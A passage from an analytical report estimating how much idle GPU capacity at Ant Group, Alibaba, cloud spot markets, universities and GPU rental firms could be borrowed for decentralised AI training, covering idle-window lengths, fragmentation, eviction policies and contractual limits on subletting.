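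Liu and Papka designed a scheduler that accounts for this overhead each time the pool changes. When they replayed Summit's logs, training in the gaps reached up to 93% of the efficiency of dedicated nodes. This is encouraging for short windows, but the test used neural networks from 2021 and Summit's fast internal network, two advantages that a decentralised run would not have.

On a cluster that belongs to one organisation, idle periods follow the phases of a project. *SAKURAONE* (2026) describes an 800-GPU system in Japan on which a team adapted large language models to medicine. Use alternated between peaks of pre-training and idle periods, but the paper does not give the length of the idle periods. The team also could not have told a borrower when the next one would begin. Runs that staff cancelled accounted for 73.5% of the GPU time that jobs occupied, because staff set a generous maximum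 length and then stopped a run once it no longer improved.

### A week on 1,100 cards

The best measurement of how long idle periods last comes from the Chinese payments company Ant Group. *ModelLess* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied online models that few people use. It sampled only services that received at most one request every 20 seconds on a reference day and used no more than ten Nvidia H20 cards. In the main week, 223 of these services, with 1,100 cards, received traffic. The researchers kept services in the sample even if they had grown busier by then.

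They recorded when each request arrived, to the second, and then simulated a simple rule. If a service receives no request for a set time, its model goes to sleep and releases its cards, and the next request calls them back. Nobody actually lent the cards during that week. The results depend heavily on how long the rule waits:

| Wait without a request | GPU-time released | Recalls per card per day | Median window | Released time in windows under 10 minutes | Released time in windows of an hour or more |
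|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 52.6% | 194 | 29 seconds | 27% | 54% |
| 60 seconds | 47.8% | 99 | 62 seconds | 21% | 59% |
| 5 minutes | 37.1% | 16 | 287 seconds | 6% | 74% |
| 30 minutes | 26.7% | 2.8 | 29 minutes | 1% | 90% |

With the 60-second wait, the typical window lasts about a minute, but 59% of the released time is in windows of an hour or more. A few long windows can contain more time than many short ones. For example, if 99 windows lasted one minute each and one lasted 150 minutes, the median would be one minute, but the long window would contain 150 of the 249 minutes, or 60%.

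A median by count is therefore a poor guide to what a borrower gets. Shi and colleagues also give the median by time, which is 2.1 hours for the 60-second wait, so half of the released time falls in windows at least that long. Both medians are needed, because the 62-second figure alone greatly understates usable capacity and the 2.1-hour figure doesn't reflect the 99 recalls a day.

The example training job from earlier gets nothing from windows under ten minutes, keeps at least 77% of any window of an hour or more, and keeps anywhere from nothing to 91% of windows in between. It would therefore turn 22% to 37% of all GPU-time into saved work with the 60-second wait, and 21% to 34% with the five-minute wait. The ranges are nearly the same, even though the five-minute wait releases a good deal less time and recalls each card only 16 times a day, because the longer wait mostly filters out windows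 that a training job could not have used anyway. A holder lending to a training job should probably not rush to release its cards.

### How quickly the holder can recover

Those shares count all the time in which the models could sleep, whether or not their users would tolerate the delay. Anyone who sends a request to a sleeping model has to wait for it to return. This wait, the recovery time, largely determines how much capacity a holder can lend.

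Ant Group's system keeps a sleeping model's parameters in the server's main memory. In tests, a large model spread over eight cards resumed in 2.9 to 4.4 seconds, compared with 244 to 277 seconds for a start from scratch. Shi and colleagues applied a fairly lenient standard to the recorded week. A service could lend its cards only if fewer than half of its requests had to wait for a sleeping model to wake and no more than 0.5% waited longer than 90 seconds.

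With a 60-second wait before release and a five-second recovery, about 38% of GPU-time was lendable, the equivalent of 417 cards. When each service used its best wait, the lendable share fell from 47.7% to 7.8% as recovery time rose from five to 240 seconds.

The 38% figure assumes a borrower that loads in five seconds and can do useful work in ten, so it does not apply to training. Shi and colleagues found little loss when loading took 30 seconds instead of two, but they did not test a five-minute load.

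How much a slower recovery reduces the lendable share depends on what the holder has promised its users. With a 60-second recovery, 42.5% of GPU-time remained lendable under the lenient standard. If the average request could be delayed by no more than two seconds, the share was 46.5% with a five-second recovery, 18.1% with 60 seconds and 8.9% with 240. If no more than 1% of requests could wait at all, about 15% was lendable even with the fastest recovery.

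Gao and colleagues wanted to use serving GPUs for part of the work of training, but they decided against switching whole GPUs between the two jobs. Reloading a model took tens of seconds in their measurements, far longer than their response-time limits allowed, so they kept both models on the same chips. Switching is more practical in Ant Group's fleet because requests are rarer and the sleeping model stays in memory. A company that runs ordinary serving software and restarts models from disk should expect a figure much closer to 8% than 38%.

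Fast recovery limits both the memory a training job can use and the time it has to leave. In Ant Group's test, the sleeping models and other saved data took up about 1.5 of the server's 2 terabytes of memory, which leaves little room for a large training run's state. The holder's user also has to wait while the borrower leaves. In the same test, the borrower released its GPUs in a median of 1.6 to 2.5 seconds. Most training jobs could not save their state that fast, so the assumption of no final save is realistic here.

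Shi and colleagues ran that test for four hours on one eight-GPU server, with an inference job as the borrower. The borrower had the GPUs for 81% of the time, but the holder interrupted it 41 times, so its average window was under five minutes. The inference job, which can pause in the middle of an answer, ran well despite the interruptions. The example training job would have spent most of those windows starting up.

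### How far the Ant Group figures reach

Shi and colleagues describe their capacity figures as upper bounds, for several reasons. The simulation treats each service as one unit whose copies are all idle together, and it doesn't check whether the free cards are in the same server. It assumes that the borrower always has work ready, and it uses the best waits, which are known only after the fact. It also measures idle time from the arrival of the last request rather than from the end of the answer, which overstates idle time for models that take long to respond.

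The sample is also unusual because the researchers chose services for being quiet. A popular chatbot would have far fewer long windows, at least outside the night. But the supply within this sample was surprisingly steady. Under the 60-second rule, at least 276 cards were lendable in 95% of minutes, though not necessarily the same cards each minute. Somewhat more was lendable in the week of China's National Day holiday, at 54.5% against 46.1% with the best waits.

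The 38% share could instead be too low, because it leaves out about 3,000 further cards serving models that received no real traffic. Ant Group keeps these models running so that it can return to an older version or run tests later, and automatic health checks keep waking them. If all of these cards were lendable, the share would rise from 38% of 1,100 cards to over 80% of about 4,000, and their idle windows would be the longest in the fleet. Shi and colleagues did not measure this, and Ant Group would probably have its own plans for the spare cards.

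Other evidence from rarely used models also suggests long idle periods. *C2CServe* (2026) analyses three weeks of requests to 89 models at Alibaba and finds that the median active model was idle in 96% of the hours observed. If those hours cover the full three weeks, such a model was active in about 20 of 504 hours. Those 20 hours can split the remaining time into at most 21 idle periods, which would average at least 23 hours each. These are idle periods for models rather than chips, and an operator needn't reserve a chip for a model that is idle for a day. Different models also tended to be busy at different times, so chips shared by several models would have shorter idle periods.

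### Lifetimes of interruptible cloud machines

Cloud companies rent out capacity they haven't sold at full price as spot capacity, charging roughly a third to a tenth of the normal rate and taking it back at short notice. The time from a spot machine's start to its preemption is the closest thing to a direct measurement of how long an outsider can use idle capacity.

In their SkyNomad study, Li and colleagues followed 16 spot machines with one H100 each in 13 of Google's data-centre zones. They assumed a job that needs all 16 and stops if it loses one. In the eight zones for which they show results, the median lifetime ranged from under one hour to over 20. The example job would keep at most 50 minutes of a window at the bottom of that range, and more than 98% of one at the top.

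These lifetimes are shorter than a single machine's because the job stops when any of the 16 machines is lost. A decentralised run could continue after losing one node, so it would have longer windows if the provider offers whole eight-GPU servers on similar terms. SkyNomad's data can't show whether the terms are similar, because its machines had one GPU each. The averages also hide periods of frequent preemption. In one zone, 90% of preemptions fell within 85 hours of a 15-day period.

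Lifetimes also had a heavy tail. Most machines lasted a few hours, but a meaningful minority lasted tens of hours. The longer a machine had survived, the longer it was likely to continue, so a borrower can benefit by waiting until a chip has been free for a while before using it. Ant Group's longer waits similarly select the windows that turn out to be long.

One zone had spot machines at night and none by day. Borrowers can escape such shortages by moving their jobs to another region, because different regions seldom ran out at the same time. But moving takes time, and Li and colleagues estimate that sending a job's 500 gigabytes of saved state would cost about $10 from the United States to Europe and $40 from Asia to the United States. The most dependable zone, which had some of the longest windows, was also four times as expensive as the cheapest, close to the full price.

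### Gaps between tenants

Idle periods could be longest when one customer of a GPU cloud has left and the next has not yet arrived. A borrower could then run for days without restarting. There appears to be no published measurement of how long these gaps last at any provider, although every provider must have the records.

Published figures show roughly how short a gap between customers can be. Before a new customer moves in, the provider updates the server's built-in software, erases the disks and installs a fresh system. Akesson and Panchasara (2026) say in *From the rack to ready* that this takes the cloud company Crusoe about 78 minutes per server when every component needs an update, and a median of under 20 minutes when the software is already current. The server restarts five or six times during a full update, so nobody else can use it. RackN, which sells software for this job, claims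 to have cut the reset of a cluster at one GPU cloud from seven days to 90 minutes. If that is right, some week-long gaps contained no usable time.

Market reports suggest that there were few long idle periods in early 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) found on-demand rentals sold out for every type of GPU. Customers were renewing H100 contracts at the rates they had signed two or three years earlier, and most providers had no H100s or H200s coming off contract. Most rentals run for six months or more, so a cluster rarely changes hands even when demand is lower. The firm based these findings on surveys and its own attempts to find capacity, not on occupancy records.

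The market had loosened slightly by the end of the year. IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'* reports that SemiAnalysis found contract prices for two of Nvidia's newer systems, the B300 and GB300, fell by 10% in November. Elon Musk, whose company was looking for GPUs to rent, said that prices were falling for blocks of fewer than about 5,000 GPUs where network speed mattered little, and rising for large, well-connected ones. If small blocks are becoming harder to rent out, they may also be idle for longer between customers. Decentralised training could use such blocks, but a fall in price is only indirect evidence of idle machines, and it doesn't show whether they stay idle for a day or a month.

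## Why idle chips often cannot be scheduled for an outsider

In October 2024, jobs that asked for eight GPUs waited a median of 4.8 hours on an Alibaba cluster of 10,365 GPUs, even though many GPUs were free. *GFS* (Duan, Xu et al., 2025) reports that, on average, about a quarter of the cluster's A100s and nearly a third of its newer H800s were not allocated to any job.

Idle chips are often scattered or of the wrong kind, so they don't add up to what a job needs. Their holder also usually has other uses for them, which take priority over an outsider's. Either problem can prevent an outsider from using the chips, even when they stay idle for long periods.

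### How free GPUs become unusable

Fragmentation is free capacity that exists only in pieces no waiting job can use. Li and colleagues, who reported the 93% allocation ratio in their study of Alibaba's 155,410-GPU fleet, identify four causes.

Some jobs request only part of a GPU, such as a quarter, which leaves the rest useless to a job that needs a whole one. This used to be a serious problem. About 80% of requests on Alibaba's clusters in July 2020 were for part of a GPU, according to Duan and colleagues, but by October 2024 nearly all were for whole GPUs, so partial requests now leave almost no capacity unusable for whole-GPU jobs.

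Jobs also leave whole GPUs unused. If a job takes two GPUs in an eight-GPU server, the other six cannot run a job that needs all eight. *Kant* (2025), which describes a scheduling system for large AI clusters, tracks the proportion of servers that are partly occupied. It notes that where jobs typically need four or eight GPUs, a server with four or six free is easier to fill than a server with only one or three free.

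A job on a GPU also needs CPUs, the general-purpose processors that fetch and prepare its data. Jobs with heavy data preparation can use up a server's CPUs while some of its GPUs are still free, and the scheduler then can't place another job there. Zhang and Liao found that Alibaba's machines ranged from 12 to 192 CPU cores per GPU.

The remaining cause is the GPUs' position in the network. Alibaba connects 32 to 64 servers to each access switch, and traffic between servers on different switches passes through further layers with less capacity. Users with large training jobs therefore often require GPUs that all sit under one switch, which in Alibaba's benchmark gave 27% more bandwidth for the exchange in which GPUs combine their gradients. Such a job cannot use idle GPUs spread across different switches, however many there are.

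Li and colleagues checked how many idle GPUs could serve requests for different numbers of GPUs and CPU cores. For requests of one GPU with eight CPU cores, 5% of the idle GPUs could not be allocated. The share was 17% for eight GPUs with 64 cores, mostly because of leftover GPUs in partly filled servers, and 28% for eight GPUs with 128 cores, mostly because of CPU shortages. Network position did not affect these figures, since each request fits inside one server.

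The losses are smaller than the mix of machines in the fleet would suggest. Zhang and Liao calculate that the 30.8% of Alibaba's machines that can host an eight-GPU job contain 74.3% of its GPUs. If idle GPUs were spread in the same proportions, at least a quarter of them would be in machines too small for such a job. The lower figure of 17% probably means that idle GPUs are concentrated in the bigger servers. High-priority jobs held 87% of Alibaba's A10s, which typically come one to a server, but only 55% of its H800s, which come eight to a server.

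Network position does matter to jobs that span many servers. Li and colleagues counted how many jobs of 128 and 256 GPUs the idle capacity could have hosted, at 12 CPU cores per GPU. They did this first with the GPUs anywhere in the cluster, then with each job confined to a single switch:

| GPU model | 128-GPU jobs, anywhere | 128-GPU jobs, one switch each | 256-GPU jobs, anywhere | 256-GPU jobs, one switch each |
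|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 8 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| L20 | 14 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| H20 | 32 | 17 | 15 | 4 |
| XPU-A (not Nvidia) | 87 | 77 | 42 | 31 |
| Mixed models | 144 | 94 | 70 | 35 |

There were enough idle A100s for eight jobs of 128, yet no switch had 128 of them free at once.

The row for mixed models is largely hypothetical. Over 99% of Alibaba's jobs specify the GPU model they require, compared with 6% in an earlier study, and fewer than 1% use more than one model. Most of the free capacity was in XPU-A chips, which jobs that require A100s cannot use.

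### What changes for a decentralised run

A decentralised run avoids the network problem almost entirely. Each server can be its own node, and a training method that tolerates internet links hundreds of times slower than a data centre's would benefit little from 27% more bandwidth. H20s come eight to a server, so the 32 jobs that fit anywhere would fill 512 free servers, and the 17 that fit under single switches would fill 272. A decentralised run could use all 512. It could also use the idle A100s that were unusable for conventional 128-GPU jobs requiring a single switch.

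*COMPASS-ABS* (2026), which proposes a scheduler that packs jobs more tightly, describes a similar case. In a replay of a public trace of Alibaba jobs, six existing schedulers kept jobs waiting throughout a 90-minute evening period, almost always while more GPUs were idle than the next job required. Over 90% of the waiting jobs needed more than 30 completely empty eight-GPU servers, and only 20 to 30 were empty at a time. A decentralised run has no such minimum, so it could have started on 20 servers and added others as they came free. But the holder would have needed those same servers for its own waiting job, and would have had to evict the borrower to start it.

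Leftover GPUs are harder to use because, with methods such as DiLoCo, each node normally holds a full copy of the model. At 16 bytes per parameter, one H20 with 96 gigabytes of memory can train a model of at most 6 billion parameters, four H20s 24 billion and eight 48 billion, even with no memory set aside for intermediate results. A remainder of one or three GPUs can therefore help train only fairly small models.

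CPU shortages also make some idle GPUs unusable, though a borrower can limit this by requesting fewer cores. The median training task at Alibaba requests 11 cores per GPU, or 88 for eight GPUs. Li and colleagues tested a similar request, eight GPUs with 96 cores, and found that 22% of idle GPUs could not be allocated, so about 78% could have served as full eight-GPU nodes for a typical training job. At a company with this many eight-GPU servers, the need for full nodes is one of the smaller limits on usable idle capacity.

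A node that meets a job's requirements may still run it slowly. Alibaba fills idle CPUs with jobs that need no GPU. On servers where those jobs used more cores than the GPU jobs did, the median device utilisation of training was 10% lower.

Holders can reduce fragmentation by moving jobs that are already running, and Alibaba does this routinely to empty whole servers. If a job has nowhere to go, the software tries to make room by moving a second job, and if necessary a third. In a replay of two months of records, this cut the number of partly filled servers by 20.2%. Users have marked 40% of tasks as too important to move, which limits the method. An outsider can't move anybody's jobs and can only use the servers as the holder's scheduler leaves them.

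### Why holders keep chips free

Keeping spare capacity is a sensible precaution. Users of Alibaba's fleet told Li and colleagues that they reserve GPUs for special events with unusually heavy traffic, as well as for daily peaks and failures. A department that gave up its chips every night might have to wait to get them back in the morning, and the wait for a full server can last hours.

Headroom is also hard to lend, because nobody knows exactly when its holder will need it, and the uncertainty grows with the length of the loan. Duan and colleagues built a scheduler that makes this calculation explicitly. For each department it forecasts a level that demand should stay under with, for example, 95% probability. It then takes the highest such level over the coming hours:

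> GPUs lendable for H hours = capacity − sum over departments of the highest likely demand in the next H hours

An operator can promise outsiders only the GPUs left over after setting aside each department's highest likely demand for the period, and none if those demands add up to more than the cluster's capacity. Suppose a cluster has 1,000 GPUs and ten departments that use 70 each on average, leaving 300 idle. If each department's highest likely demand is 85 GPUs over the next hour and 95 over the next day, the operator can promise 150 GPUs for an hour but only 50 for a day. A training job that needs GPUs reliably for a long time can therefore use only a small part of the idle capacity.

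Adding up the ten departments' peak demand gives a conservative estimate, since they seldom peak at the same time. One department that Duan and colleagues studied used 35.7% fewer GPUs at weekends, while another showed no such drop. Their scheduler partly corrects for this by lending more GPUs when borrowers' jobs queue for a long time and evictions are rare, and fewer when evictions become frequent.

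### How Alibaba fills its own gaps

Alibaba lends headroom internally, through a system called SpotGPU:

1. A department labels one of its high-priority tasks as "Standby" for a period it chooses, and Alibaba pays it a rebate for doing so.
2. The system redirects the task's incoming requests and replaces its main program with one that does nothing. This frees the GPUs and CPUs, but the task's software environment stays on the server so that it can restart quickly.
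3. The scheduler gives the chips to low-priority jobs, which pay less.
4. When the department needs its chips back, the system signals the low-priority job to stop. The job has at most 60 seconds to save its work and exit, after which the system kills it.
5. The original task resumes on the same chips.

Evictions took 13 seconds on average, and 95% took no more than 48 seconds. Standby time surged daily at midnight, to as much as 10,000 GPU-hours. If that is an hourly total, it equals about 10,000 GPUs, or 6% of the fleet. Low-priority jobs used 90% of standby time on average, so little was left over even at midnight.

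Offline inference suits this arrangement well, and 98.6% of such jobs at Alibaba are low-priority. But 94.1% of training jobs run at the higher price, on chips that nobody can take away. This is a bad sign for anyone hoping to train on borrowed chips, because Alibaba's own teams rarely accept interruptions to training, even for a discount.

One reason may be that 60 seconds is too short to move a large training job's state off a server. The 500 gigabytes of saved state in the *SkyNomad* study's example would take 400 seconds to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection, so the job would have to restart from its last regular save.

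The rule for choosing which job to evict also works against careful borrowers. When a high-priority job needs chips that low-priority jobs hold, the scheduler compares how much work each eviction would waste:

> Cost of evicting a job = its number of GPUs × time since its last save

Suppose one eight-GPU job last saved its progress two minutes ago and another did so 40 minutes ago. Evicting the first would waste 16 GPU-minutes of work and evicting the second would waste 320, so the scheduler evicts the first. This is sensible for the cluster as a whole, and in simulation the scheduler shortened low-priority jobs' completion time by 24%. But it also means that saving often, which limits the work lost to an interruption, makes a job more likely to be interrupted.

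The eviction rate depends heavily on the time of day. In Duan and colleagues' records from October 2024, it averaged 49.5% for low-priority jobs, peaking at 93.5% between ten and noon and falling to 2.3% in off-peak hours. Their new scheduler cut the rate by a third, but the daily pattern would presumably persist under any scheduler because high-priority jobs mostly arrive during the day. A borrower can therefore expect few interruptions at night but should expect to have nearly all its jobs evicted by late morning.

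Low-priority jobs raised Alibaba's allocation ratio from 68% to 93%, leaving 7% of its GPUs, roughly 11,000, unallocated. The unallocated share was higher among the stronger training chips, at 13% of H800s and 19% of A100s. However, more than half of Alibaba's fleet comes from makers other than Nvidia, and a borrower whose software runs only on Nvidia hardware could not use those chips.

Multiplying that 7% by the 78% that could serve as full nodes would be a mistake, because the 78% is a share of a much larger pool. Li and colleagues' counts of unallocatable GPUs imply that about 30,000 were idle in total, nearly three times as many as the 7% represents. The counts for large jobs also imply a larger pool. Thirty-two jobs of 128 H20s need 4,096 chips, but on average only about 1,300 H20s, 5% of the fleet's roughly 26,000, were unallocated after low-priority jobs had taken their share. The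 fragmentation figures therefore probably include chips that low-priority jobs normally fill. Most of those jobs need a single GPU and fit almost anywhere, so the chips they leave unused are probably harder to assemble into full nodes.

*Beyond Scalar Flexibility* (2026), which reconstructs the same fleet's electricity demand, also suggests that the pool of unallocated GPUs is small. It estimates that these GPUs' idle power is only 1.58% of the computing equipment's power draw. Their share of the fleet's GPUs must be higher, because an idle GPU draws far less power than a busy one, but it is probably still small.

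### Other companies' uses for their spare capacity

Other holders have found their own uses for quiet periods. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, described its approach in an article of 1 March 2025, which Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%* summarises. DeepSeek ran its V3 and R1 models on all the servers in the pool by day, and moved some of them to research and training at night, when demand fell. Over 24 hours at the end of February 2025, serving the models took 278 eight-GPU servers at peak and about 227 on average. The average gap of about 51 servers, or 18% of the peak, all went to DeepSeek's own work.

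An 18% gap is modest compared with those in the Microsoft and OpenAI logs, where peak load was 1.7 to 4.1 times the average. DeepSeek's figure covers only one day, during a surge of interest in the company. DeepSeek had also started to discount night-time use the day before the measurement began. BNN Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Slashes Off-Peak Prices to Balance Out AI Demand* (2025) lists the discounted prices as half the usual price for V3 and a quarter for R1, between 12:30 and 8:30 a.m. Beijing time. If customers responded quickly, the discount had already narrowed the gap.

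DeepSeek has since extended the policy. In August, Rai (2026) reported in *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times* that peak-hour rates would rise to more than four times the previous price, with off-peak use at half the peak rate. The Standard reported that weekends would also count as off-peak, which DeepSeek said would help it balance computing capacity. According to DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing*, peak hours run from 9 a.m. to noon and from 2 to 6 p.m. Beijing time on weekdays, which is 35 of the 168 hours in a week. DeepSeek seems to have spare capacity for much of the remaining time, and is trying to fill it with its own customers' work.

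Google and OpenAI sell spare capacity as cheap, slow inference. Google's *Flex inference* offers a 50% discount for requests that run on off-peak capacity and may take one to 15 minutes, and its batch service offers the same discount for requests that may take up to 24 hours. In *New ways to balance cost and reliability in the Gemini API*, Google promises customers who pay 75% to 100% above the standard price that their requests will not lose their place even at peak times. OpenAI has a similar discounted service that responds more slowly and occasionally refuses requests when capacity is short.

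These services can use idle time that training can't, because the model is already on the chip and a delayed request can fill a gap of a few seconds. The example training job needs a gap of 15 minutes.

There may be room for many more such services. *Spot Markets for AI Inference* (2026) simulates a fleet in which interactive requests occupy 49% of the accelerators on average, ranging from 33% to 68% over the day. It proposes selling the rest at a price that moves with supply and demand, because today's batch services mostly ration access through queues and limits. The 49% is an assumption and doesn't measure any real fleet. A provider with that much spare capacity could more easily sell extra inference than admit an outsider's training job, since it already has the customers, the billing and the loaded model.

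AI companies also have their own training work that suits idle periods. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks many times and learns from the results. These attempts, known as rollouts, are a form of inference, and Gao and colleagues moved them onto GPUs that were already serving customers.

Spot capacity is the only rival use of idle chips open to an outsider. A decentralised project can rent it like anyone else, and its only scheduling constraint is the cloud company's ordinary rules. But it has to outbid all the other customers who want cheap computing.

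University clusters have more slack. The National Research Platform links computers at more than 70 sites, mostly in the United States, into a single cluster with over 1,400 GPUs. It accepts low-priority jobs from the OSG, a consortium that shares computing between scientific institutions, and stops them when its own users need the machines (Weitzel, Graves and colleagues, 2025, *The National Research Platform*). These jobs received 6.5 million CPU-hours in 2024, a useful amount compared with the 50 million used by the platform's own users. However, the figure covers only CPU time.

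Research groups used 6.6 million GPU-hours on the platform over 12 months, while 1,400 GPUs running all year could supply 12.3 million. If the platform had that many throughout, about 46% of its GPU-hours went unclaimed, and somewhat less if it was still adding GPUs. These GPUs are spread over dozens of sites, so they would suit a decentralised run better than they suit conventional training. However, they range from gaming cards such as the RTX 2080 Ti to Nvidia's recent data-centre chips, so many would be too small to serve as nodes for a large model.

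### Whether better scheduling uses up the spare capacity

Alibaba's experience suggests that idle capacity shrinks as its owners learn to use it. On the cluster that Duan and colleagues studied in October 2024, jobs held between 63% and 85% of the GPUs, depending on the GPU model. Their scheduler raised the allocation rate by up to 22.8% on production clusters, and they estimate the benefit at about $460,000 a month for a cluster of more than 10,000 GPUs. A benefit that large gives any company with a large fleet a good reason to use its idle GPUs itself before offering them to outsiders.

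But the 93% counts only chips that a job holds, and many of those chips are idle. In Shi and colleagues' study of Ant Group, all the cards were allocated but had no requests about half of the time. Recovering that time takes software that puts a model to sleep and wakes it within seconds, because placing more jobs can't recover it. A holder with such software can lend to outsiders as easily as to its own departments. Standby tasks, fast evictions and packing jobs onto fewer servers also make idle chips easier to lend to either, so better scheduling could increase the supply to outsiders if holders chose to offer it.

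Chips already running low-priority jobs may still be available to a higher bidder. A borrower who outbid all of Alibaba's low-priority users could in principle reach 32% of the fleet instead of 7%, but hardly any borrower who relies on free or nearly free chips would get close to that.

Some chips also sit idle for reasons that have little to do with the scheduler. Duan and colleagues examined three groups of A100s over a week and found that two contained servers that were idle the whole time. New chips also arrive before there is work for them. Alibaba's fleet grew from 111,321 to 155,410 GPUs during the six-month trace. High-priority jobs held only 43% of its XPU-A chips on average, although demand rose 2.5-fold after engineers improved the software. A borrower would have needed the improved software too, so new chips are often idle when outsiders are least able to use them.

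The gains at Alibaba also depended on specialist engineers and a fleet big enough to mix many kinds of work. Smaller holders usually have neither. On the National Research Platform, a reservation system for A100s raised average GPU utilisation from 21.5% to 31.4%, which is still low. Clusters like these will probably stay underused for longer than those of the big companies, but they hold far fewer chips.

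## Whether holders may and will lend their chips

Suppose CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in renting out GPUs, has reserved an eight-GPU server for OpenAI, and OpenAI has assigned it to one of its research teams. The team's run ends at 2 a.m. and the next one starts at 10, so the server is idle for eight hours. An outsider who wanted to use the server during those hours would need permission, and neither CoreWeave, OpenAI nor the research team could give it alone.

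### Who may lend an idle hour

In this example CoreWeave both owns and runs the server. Elsewhere the owner may be an investor who has a specialist run it. Hydra Host operates GPUs for family offices, data centres and energy companies, according to Ornn (2025), a company that tracks GPU prices. In such cases an outsider has to persuade both the owner and the operator.

CoreWeave has already sold the hours that its customers leave idle. According to its *2025 Annual Report*, customers generally sign for several years and buy a fixed amount of capacity on a take-or-pay basis, paying for it whether or not they use it. At the end of 2025 the contracts averaged about five years, and the company had $60.7 billion of contracted business still to deliver. It also borrows against these contracts to build its data centres. Because customers pay either way, neither CoreWeave nor its lenders lose income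 when a customer's server sits idle.

CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, signed in May 2025, prevents it from renting the same server to a second customer, because a reservation gives the customer "exclusive use" of a set amount and type of hardware. CoreWeave may suspend access only in a few cases, such as a court order, an unpaid bill or an outage that both sides have agreed to. It must announce planned maintenance at least five business days ahead. It has also promised to meet agreed service levels, which is a good reason to keep some unreserved servers free to replace ones that fail. CoreWeave could rent OpenAI's servers to someone else only after ending the contract, and it would then have to deduct the proceeds from what OpenAI still owed.

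Nvidia must buy excess capacity that CoreWeave's customers do not use, under an agreement that runs through 2032, according to Bloomberg Law's *CoreWeave Says Nvidia Cloud Contract Valued at $6.3 Billion* (2025). The agreement presumably covers only capacity that CoreWeave has not sold, because customers' exclusive reservations make it very unlikely that idle reserved servers are included. CoreWeave therefore has little reason to offer its unsold capacity cheaply to strangers. It may not have much to offer either. Its chief executive, Michael Intrator, said with the 2025 results that supply was tight even for older GPUs, according to Constellation Research's *CoreWeave tops $5 billion in revenue for 2025*.

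OpenAI has the strongest motive to lend the eight hours, because it pays for them anyway. But it may not rent, lease or resell any part of CoreWeave's service to a third party "unless mutually agreed", and may use it only for its own business and that of its affiliates. CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta similarly requires written approval before Meta rents or leases out the service or transfers any of its rights. CoreWeave could consent in either case, but a tenant that sublets cheaply would compete with CoreWeave's own sales, so CoreWeave would probably refuse or ask for a share.

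Under its contract with CoreWeave, OpenAI's own business includes providing services to its customers, so it can sell the output of models that run on these chips and could plausibly sell training as a service too. A tenant might also join a decentralised run itself, using its own account and for its own benefit, without transferring any rights. Whether this would count as the tenant's own business is a legal question that the contracts' drafters probably did not consider.

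AWS, Amazon's cloud company, has different rules for different kinds of reservation. An On-Demand Capacity Reservation holds machines for a customer to use at any time. According to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes in companies' terms, AWS added an explicit ban on reselling these reservations in July 2026. AWS may cancel the purchase or shut down the machines if it suspects resale.

An AWS Capacity Block reserves GPUs for a fixed period, typically days or weeks, and the customer pays for the whole period upfront. Customers may not request one through a third party, so a broker cannot buy blocks for borrowers. However, AWS lets customers sell the remainder of a Reserved Instance, a longer commitment to a type of machine at a lower price, if more than a month remains and AWS has received the upfront payment. This helps a company abandoning a project, but not one whose machines are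 idle for a single night.

AWS makes sharing much easier inside one company. Since February 2026, an organisation has been able to share a Capacity Block among its own accounts at no extra charge, so colleagues can use reserved GPUs that would otherwise sit idle (AWS, *Amazon EC2 capacity blocks for ML can be shared across multiple accounts*, 2026).

A company may not have the right to lend even the hardware in its own building. AWS installs equipment called Outposts on customers' premises, and its terms (AWS, 2026) forbid customers to transfer the equipment, or any interest in it, to anyone.

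The research team has the least authority of all, because it can start jobs on the server but cannot make agreements for OpenAI. OpenAI is responsible to CoreWeave for everything its users do, and must make reasonable efforts to suspend a user who breaks the rules. An engineer who ran a volunteer project's software overnight would gain nothing and risk losing access to the cluster.

These rules matter a great deal for the most quoted idle figure, the 95% implied by Cast AI's 5% utilisation, because it comes entirely from machines that companies rent from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A company that rents by the hour can return an idle machine and stop paying, and the cloud company can then offer it as spot capacity. A company that has reserved a machine can't do that, and on AWS it mostly can't pass the machine on either. Tenants could therefore lend very little of the 95% directly, even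 if they wanted to.

Resale bans do not apply to owners who run their chips for themselves. Households, universities and the big technology companies can generally lend such chips freely, although grant conditions may restrict universities. The technology companies own by far the most of these chips, and also have the most uses of their own for idle capacity.

### Markets for spare GPU time

A strategist at io.net, a marketplace for GPU time, argues in TechRadar's *Why 95% of enterprise GPUs sit idle* that the hardware and the demand both exist and only a way to match them is missing. In the kind of network the article describes, owners connect their machines, the network checks what each one can do, and software groups compatible machines and assigns jobs. Urgent jobs go to fast hardware nearby, and overnight training goes to cheaper, more widely spread machines. The article uses Cast AI's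 5% figure to estimate the size of the opportunity but does not discuss the contracts that bind most of the tenants it covers.

Several companies already match buyers and sellers of GPU capacity. Ornn finds capacity at smaller cloud companies and data centres for start-ups that will pay for short contracts. Investors were discussing valuing Ornn at about $1 billion, according to Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?* (November 2026). In May 2025, Nvidia announced its own marketplace, DGX Cloud Lepton, with capacity from CoreWeave and other cloud companies. But these marketplaces mostly serve sellers whose business is renting out GPUs, so a bank or hospital with an idle cluster would first have to become one.

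Few figures have been published on how many chips holders lend. According to Ornn, Hydra Host managed more than 30,000 GPUs at over 50 locations in October 2025. That is about a fifth as many as in Alibaba's fleet, but it includes all the GPUs under management, not only idle ones. Start-ups that link idle GPUs over the internet had reached only a few hundred chips by February 2025, according to insideHPC. Such networks might also grow without drawing on idle chips. Berkeley Compute, a company covered in the same article, invited people to buy new GPUs as an investment and have them installed in professional data centres.

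Two exchange operators, CME and ICE, plan futures contracts tied to GPU rental prices. Neither had regulatory approval by November 2026, and CME had already missed its target date of 5 October. US regulators were asking whether GPU time is standardised enough for a futures market. Such a market would make it easier for holders to price idle hours, but it would not give tenants the right to sell them.

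China has tried to organise the resale of surplus capacity as national policy. In 2022 the government launched the "Eastern Data, Western Computing" project, which concentrated data centres in western regions with cheap energy. Local governments and investors then built faster than customers arrived. In a Reuters investigation carried by Malay Mail (2025), four people put the centres' utilisation at around 20% to 30%. They may have meant the share of chips rented or the share of computing power in use, and the two can be very different. State investment in the centres rose from about 2.4 billion yuan in 2023 to 24.7 billion in 2024, and more than 100 projects were cancelled in the 18 months before the report, compared with 11 in all of 2023.

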